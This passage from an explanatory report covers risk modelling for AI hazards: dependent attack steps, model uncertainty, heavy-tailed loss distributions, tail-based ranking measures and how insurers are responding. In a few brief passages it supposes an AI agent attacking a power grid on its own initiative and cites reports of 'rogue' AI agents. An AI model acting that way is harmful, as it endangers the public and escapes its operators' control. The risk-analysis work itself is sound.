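Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is safe only if each one is estimated on the condition that the earlier steps have already happened. In the cyber models, experts do this for the steps within an attack by estimating the chance that an attacker succeeds at each step given success at the one before. But the condition is easy to forget. Suppose half of all companies are weakly defended, so that attackers have a 95% chance at each of ten steps, and half are well defended, so that attackers have a 65% chance. The average is 80% per step, and multiplying that across ten steps gives an 11% chance of overall success. The true figure is 31%, almost all of it from the weakly defended companies, because an attacker who has got through nine steps is probably attacking one of those companies and will probably get through the tenth.

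*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. Statistical tools can model them, including copulas, which are functions that link separate distributions so that high values tend to occur together. But someone has to estimate the strength of each link, usually with as little evidence as there is for the probabilities themselves. A simpler check is to run the model once with the steps independent and once with a plausible common cause, as in the blackout example, and see whether the decision changes.

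### Routes that nobody drew

As with the NRC's scores for near misses, the estimate will be too low if the tree leaves out a route to disaster. Analysts can correct a wrong probability when better data arrive, but nothing in the model shows them that a branch is missing.

The largest gap in the SaferAI models is for unprecedented hazards, because the team favoured attacks that were already common. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody yet attempts a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so someone has to estimate the new number from scratch instead of multiplying the baseline. They think that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. The nine scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk, since the team often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate. The companion methodology isn't meant to cover diffuse harms such as disruption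 of the labour market.

Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so for a blackout caused by human attackers, the official has a baseline to which she can apply an uplift. She has no such baseline for an AI agent that attacks a grid on its own initiative, and can draw only on the intrusions of 2026. She should model the two routes separately and add the results. She should also list the routes she left out, such as an AI system that grid operators installed and that fails on a hot afternoon.

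### When the model is the main uncertainty

Under US safety rules, aircraft failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to once in 114,155 aircraft-years in their methodology paper. Anyone who claims a probability that low for a new AI system must be relying on a model, which may be wrong.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

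P(event) = P(event, if sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if flawed) × P(flawed)

The second part hardly matters when the calculated probability is large, but it can be nearly the whole answer when that probability is tiny. Serious analysts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted. They had assumed it would not, an error that checking the arithmetic again would not have revealed.

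Suppose the official's more optimistic model is right that the blackout has a yearly chance of 0.0005%. That is a hundredth of the 0.05% at which spare transformers pay for themselves, so she shouldn't buy them. But she gives the model a 5% chance of being badly wrong, perhaps because it omits a route or a common cause. In that case she would fall back on her highest estimate, 1% a year. The full probability is:

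0.95 × 0.0005% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.0505%

This is about 100 times the model's figure and just above the break-even point. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Even if she spent another year refining the steps and reduced the model's figure to 0.00005%, the total would still be about 0.05%.

The two new numbers are also judgements. If the chance of a flaw were 1% instead of 5%, the total would be about 0.01%, and the transformers would no longer be worth buying. But she now knows to investigate the chance of a flaw. She could have a second team build its own model without seeing hers, or pay engineers to look for routes she has missed. Either could change her 5%, while more precise estimates of the existing steps could not.

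## When rare extremes make up most of the loss

In each calculation so far, the official has used a single figure for the cost of the blackout, $893 billion in one and $100 billion in another. But blackouts range from an evening without lights in one district to weeks without power across a country, and the few largest may cause most of the total damage. When losses are heavy-tailed like this, a record that lacks the extremes is a poor guide to the average, and even the true average may be a poor basis for ranking.

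### How a power law behaves

The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law, or Pareto distribution:

P(loss above x) = (x ÷ x_min)^(−α)

Here x_min is the smallest loss the model covers, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. (Some papers give the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1.) If α is above 1, the average loss is x_min × α ÷ (α − 1), and the largest fraction p of events carries a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total:

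| α | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Average loss, in multiples of x_min | Share of the total from the largest 1% of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.16 | 14 | 7.25 | 53% |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | tends to 100% |
| 0.74 | 5.5 | infinite | tends to 100% |

The mean becomes infinite when α falls to 1. At that value, losses between $10 million and $100 million are on average ten times as large as losses between $1 million and $10 million and one-tenth as common, so both bands add the same amount to the mean. Every higher tenfold band also adds that amount, and the bands have no upper limit. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

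Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend using these models even though the world's limited wealth keeps any real loss finite. They argue that the models often fit the data better than the alternatives, and that corrections that make the mean finite can give varying or misleading results. They collect estimates of α for many hazards, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses.

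### Why short records look safe

Suppose 99 in 100 AI-related outages cost $1 million and the other one costs $1 billion. The true average is about $11 million. A record of 20 outages has an 82% chance of containing no $1 billion outage, and its average is then $1 million. If it contains exactly one, the average is about $51 million.

These outages should rank above an equally frequent hazard that always costs $5 million, but in 82% of possible records they rank below it, and they move up only after the first disaster. Averaging is unbiased because the errors cancel out across all possible records. But the official has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

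A power law gives a similar result. With α = 1.16 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the true average loss is $7.25 million. About 37% of 100-event records include no loss from the largest 1% of the distribution, and the average loss in those records is typically about $3.4 million.

If α is below 1, the average loss doesn't settle on a value as the record gets longer. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates α at about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. At that value, making the record ten times as long multiplies the total loss by about 27, so the average loss per breach rises 2.7-fold.

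### Terrorism, with one event far above the rest

Researchers can sometimes estimate extremes they have never seen by fitting the tail of a distribution to smaller events and extending it. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) tested this on the attacks of 11 September 2001, using a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. It counted the 2,749 deaths in New York as one event. The next largest attack killed about 500 people.

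They removed the New York attack and drew thousands of random samples from the remaining data. To each sample they fitted a tail for attacks with at least ten deaths, then calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. A power law with α of about 1.4 fitted the data, but so did two curves that fall faster at the extreme, so they reported all three. They also made forecasts for 2012–2021, which depended on how many deadly attacks there would be each year:

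| Tail model | Chance in 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, with 400 attacks a year | With 2,000 | With 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When they also estimated from the data where the tail begins, the power law gave a 35% chance. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, since a chance between 11% and 35% is far from negligible.

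The uncertainty is wider than that range. International attacks made up only 12% of the data, but fitting them separately gave a 48% chance of such an event, and fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56% overall. International attacks can't be more likely to include such an event than all attacks, so the estimate depends on how the analyst groups the events as well as on the choice of curve.

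The method assumes that attack sizes are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption and the choice of tail model when the journal published the paper. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects more generally to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption would be foolish in a very strong sense, but think the data justify it for worldwide patterns over decades.

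### Pandemics, with a ceiling on the loss

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19. They capped the possible deaths from an epidemic at the world population, 7.7 billion. They then stretched the scale so that this ceiling moved to infinity, fitted a distribution to the tail of the stretched data, and converted the result back to the original scale.

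The fit gave an α of about 0.62, which would mean an infinite average without the ceiling. With the ceiling, the estimated average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The result changed little when Cirillo and Taleb randomly altered every death toll by up to 20% or left out up to seven epidemics. But only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold, and they acknowledge that the standard error is large enough that α could be above 1.

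In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, explains the same data equally well. He simulated 72 epidemics from it and got the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The fitted α also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as expected with a log-normal.

Corral's parameters give a finite mean, but it is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average of 4.9 million. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist, so his model also needs an upper limit on deaths. The historical record can't show which curve is right, because the two differ mainly at death tolls that no epidemic has reached.

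### Cyber losses, measured by victims

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, applied the same idea to cyber events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. Claims show what insurers cover rather than the full loss, so the researchers measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more were all among the ten largest by this measure.

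The fit gave an α of 0.74. The largest event by number of victims was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. On average, the fitted models predicted an event of that size every 4 years, one ten times as large every 28 years and one 100 times as large every 206 years. The paper puts the loss from the largest of these at $200 billion, assuming that the MOVEit attack cost $2 billion and that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims.

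The 206-year return period is an average over 10,000 refits, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A risk score needs the average yearly probability instead, because averaging return periods makes an event look too rare. If two equally credible models give return periods of 20 and 1,000 years, the average return period is 510 years, but the average yearly probability is 2.55%, or once in 39 years.

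With α below 1, the expected annual loss also depends on the largest loss the analyst allows. Suppose an event costing at least $2 billion happens every 4.2 years, with α = 0.74. If no event can cost more than $200 billion, the expected loss from these events is about $5 billion a year. It rises to $10 billion with a ceiling of $2 trillion and $19 billion with a ceiling of $20 trillion. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling nearly doubles the score, but the analyst can't determine the right ceiling from the claims data.

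Henderson and colleagues chose the pure power law to get a worst-case bound, although two curves with thinner tails fitted slightly better. They also suggest that news of a large attack may limit its spread. During NotPetya in 2017, for example, companies that had heard about the attack switched off their computers before it could reach them.

### Whether AI incidents allow such a fit

To make a similar estimate, the official would need dozens of losses, preferably hundreds, measured in the same unit and produced by much the same process. The five agent intrusions of 2026 are too few and have no dollar figures. The AI Incident Database has enough entries, but they include both fake videos and car crashes, and their severity grades are ordinal scores. The FBI's 22,364 complaints come closest, but the official could use a tail fitted to frauds only to predict a very large fraud, because whatever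 would make an attack on a grid catastrophic plays no part in a fraud.

The process that produces AI incidents also changes, because AI systems change within months. Clauset and Woodard's method recovered known probabilities to within a few percent from about 100 simulated events, but the simulated process never changed.

She could instead fit a tail to data on ordinary blackouts. Henderson and colleagues list power outages among the events whose sizes follow power laws, and the fit would give her a range of damage in place of her single price. It wouldn't give her the probability of an AI-run attack, and it might understate the damage, because an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose which substations to hit.

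### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman extended the problem of infinite averages from money to welfare in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" assumes that people learn how variable the future is from limited data, and this extra uncertainty makes the tail of possible outcomes heavier. It also uses a standard assumption in economics that each further loss hurts more the poorer people already are, without limit. Together, these assumptions make the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption infinite, which implies that society should give up almost anything today to secure it.

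Chen and Wang introduce infinite means with the St. Petersburg paradox, which shows how this can happen. In the original game, a player wins $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

Now suppose a catastrophe halves the world's consumption once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, and so on, and each halving doubles the harm. Each possibility again adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total is infinite, even though nobody can lose more than everything they have.

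William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost any price to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, but people don't behave that way. He also ran his own model of the climate and the economy with extreme values, and found that governments could avoid catastrophe if they responded as the danger became clear.

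Removing the infinity doesn't restore a reliable ranking, though Nordhaus is right that it comes from the assumptions. Weitzman considered limiting the harm based on the value people place on survival, and found that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. The official can't rank two AI hazards that both have infinite expected losses, and if she caps the losses, the ranking may reflect the caps. The caps are defensible, but she should publish them with the score and try others. Nordhaus's point about governments also applies less well to a sudden blackout, which leaves little time to respond.

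### Measures that look at the tail

An official can compare two hazards without using averages. If, for every size of loss, hazard A is at least as likely as hazard B to exceed it, then A is at least as bad, even if both means are infinite. Chen and Wang call this the stochastic order. It often gives no answer, because a frequent hazard is more likely to cause small losses and a rare one is more likely to cause enormous losses. The official then has to decide which losses matter most.

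Suppose fraud costs $1 billion in 95% of years and $3 billion in the other 5%. Blackouts cost nothing in 97.9% of years, $2 billion in 2% and $500 billion in 0.1%. The table applies several measures to these invented figures:

| Measure | Fraud | Blackout | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected annual loss | $1.1 billion | $0.54 billion | Fraud |
| Chance of losing more than $1.5 billion | 5% | 2.1% | Fraud |
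| Chance of losing more than $10 billion | 0% | 0.1% | Blackout |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $3 billion | $51.8 billion | Blackout |
| Reasonable worst case, leaving out losses with a chance below 1% | $3 billion | $2 billion | Fraud |
| Reasonable worst case, leaving out losses with a chance below 0.01% | $3 billion | $500 billion | Blackout |
| Largest regret if the money goes to the other hazard | $1.5 billion | $249.5 billion | Blackout |

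The *probability of exceeding a threshold* is easy to explain and stays meaningful when the mean is infinite. It suits an organisation that would fail if its losses passed a certain level, such as an insurer with $10 billion of reserves. But with a $10 billion threshold, losses of $11 billion and $500 billion count the same, and moving the threshold reverses the ranking here.

The *average loss in the worst 1% of cases* depends on both how bad the extremes are and how likely they are. If the $500 billion blackout had a chance of one in 100,000 a year instead of one in 1,000, the blackout's average would fall to $2.5 billion and fraud would rank first. However, if the mean loss is infinite, this average is too.

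With a *reasonable worst case*, as in the British register, the assessors' cut-off decides whether the blackout costs $2 billion or $500 billion.

*Minimax regret* compares actions rather than hazards. Suppose the official can afford one measure, which would halve the damage from either fraud or blackouts. If she chooses blackouts, her largest possible regret is $1.5 billion, the amount that protection against fraud would have saved in a bad year for fraud with no blackout. If she chooses fraud and the large blackout happens, she saves $0.5 billion instead of $250 billion, a regret of $249.5 billion. The rule is to choose the action with the smaller maximum regret, so she protects the grid. She would do the same if the chance of the blackout were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

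### Whether imagined catastrophes crowd out real harms

Critics of tail-weighted scores object that anyone can push a risk to the top of the ranking by imagining a worse outcome. Losses from fraud have been measured, while the size of a hypothetical catastrophe is chosen by whoever proposes it. If the imagined damage can grow faster than its probability falls, money goes to whoever describes the most extreme scenario, and people whom AI is harming now get less help.

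This is a decisive objection to minimax regret when nobody limits which scenarios count. It also applies to expected loss if there is no cap and α is 1 or less. At α = 0.74, for example, each tenfold band of losses adds about 80% more to the average than the band below it. But not all heavy tails have this effect. At α = 1.4, each band adds only about 40% as much to the average as the one below, so imagining ever larger events soon makes little difference to it.

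Defenders can also reply that a hazard's high rank doesn't mean it should get the whole budget, because the money should go to the measures that avoid the most loss per dollar. For many imagined catastrophes, no measure would plausibly reduce the risk, so they would get no money.

Another reply is to keep two lists, one ranked by expected loss and the other by tail loss, each with its own budget. Fraud victims would then not lose out to extreme scenarios every year, although somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money between the lists. The official could also require each scenario on the tail list to have a stated mechanism, a probability and an upper limit on its damage before it is considered for funding.

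### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation*, the 2025 paper that contrasted AI with medicines, proposes an institution that would produce such scenarios. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. The institution would try to imagine events in the last group before they happen. The paper uses Taleb's phrase "the Lucretius problem" for the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst past event.

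The procedure runs in rounds. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what the AI system does and where someone could have stopped it. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate the story's probability and losses, and revise their estimates in response to real events. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and starts another round.

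The model for this is an exercise the US government already runs under its terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings in the area.

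The proposal keeps writers and underwriters independent, and its mathematical analysis supports this. Separating them also makes sense psychologically, because a writer who has spent weeks making a blackout believable is a poor judge of its probability. Detail makes a story more vivid and its cost easier to estimate, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely.

The Atlanta exercise tests only the easier half of the proposal, because insurers estimated losses but not a probability. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate both, and do so for a whole group of similar events, since the chance of any one exact scenario is close to zero. The paper's mathematical model also assumes that each type of catastrophe has a finite average loss, which is in doubt for the heaviest tails. The procedure could still help the official, because it would produce a public list of scenarios with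 estimates that others can challenge.

### What insurers do now

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that they have few claims for losses caused by AI, which makes these risks hard to price. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often use simulations instead to test how often a system makes errors. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers that specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions. The head of one such insurer, Testudo, said that cover on the scale of billions does not exist.

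Part of the difficulty is that many losses could happen at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

When losses are heavy-tailed, pooling them can increase an insurer's risk even if they are independent. Suppose 100 insurers each face one such loss and agree to split the total equally. If α is 1.5, sharing makes any one insurer about a tenth as likely to face a given very large bill. If α is 0.74, it makes that bill about 3.3 times as likely, because one of them will probably have an enormous loss and everyone pays part of it. Chen and Wang warn that many familiar results reverse in this way when the mean is infinite.

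Insurers have responded differently across the market. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US insurance policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. One of these, described in National Law Review's *Client Alert*, removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. It is less clear how many insurers use the exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, write that most large insurers have adopted that wording or something broader, whereas Hindustan Times says AIG and Chubb have the option to use it in future.

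Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly not excluded AI-related attacks. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, reported in December that exclusions for attacks like the one on Hugging Face were not yet widespread. Some cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI-related attacks. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that some insurers exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once. Those insurers would still cover ordinary losses but not the rare, extreme ones.

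Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic about cyber catastrophes in general. They point out that five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion and the insurance market survived. But Reuters puts the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, so covering even part of a $200 billion loss could cost insurers many years of premiums.

The official can't infer a probability from any of this. A refusal to insure may mean that the insurer thinks a catastrophe is likely, that it can't estimate the chance, or that it couldn't pay. The price of a policy with a $50 million limit reflects only the first $50 million of a loss. No insurer would accept unlimited liability for nuclear accidents in the 1950s either, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and had the government cover part of the larger losses.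 Some insurance officials now want a similar government backstop for AI, which would make the government responsible for the part of the loss that insurers have been unable to price.
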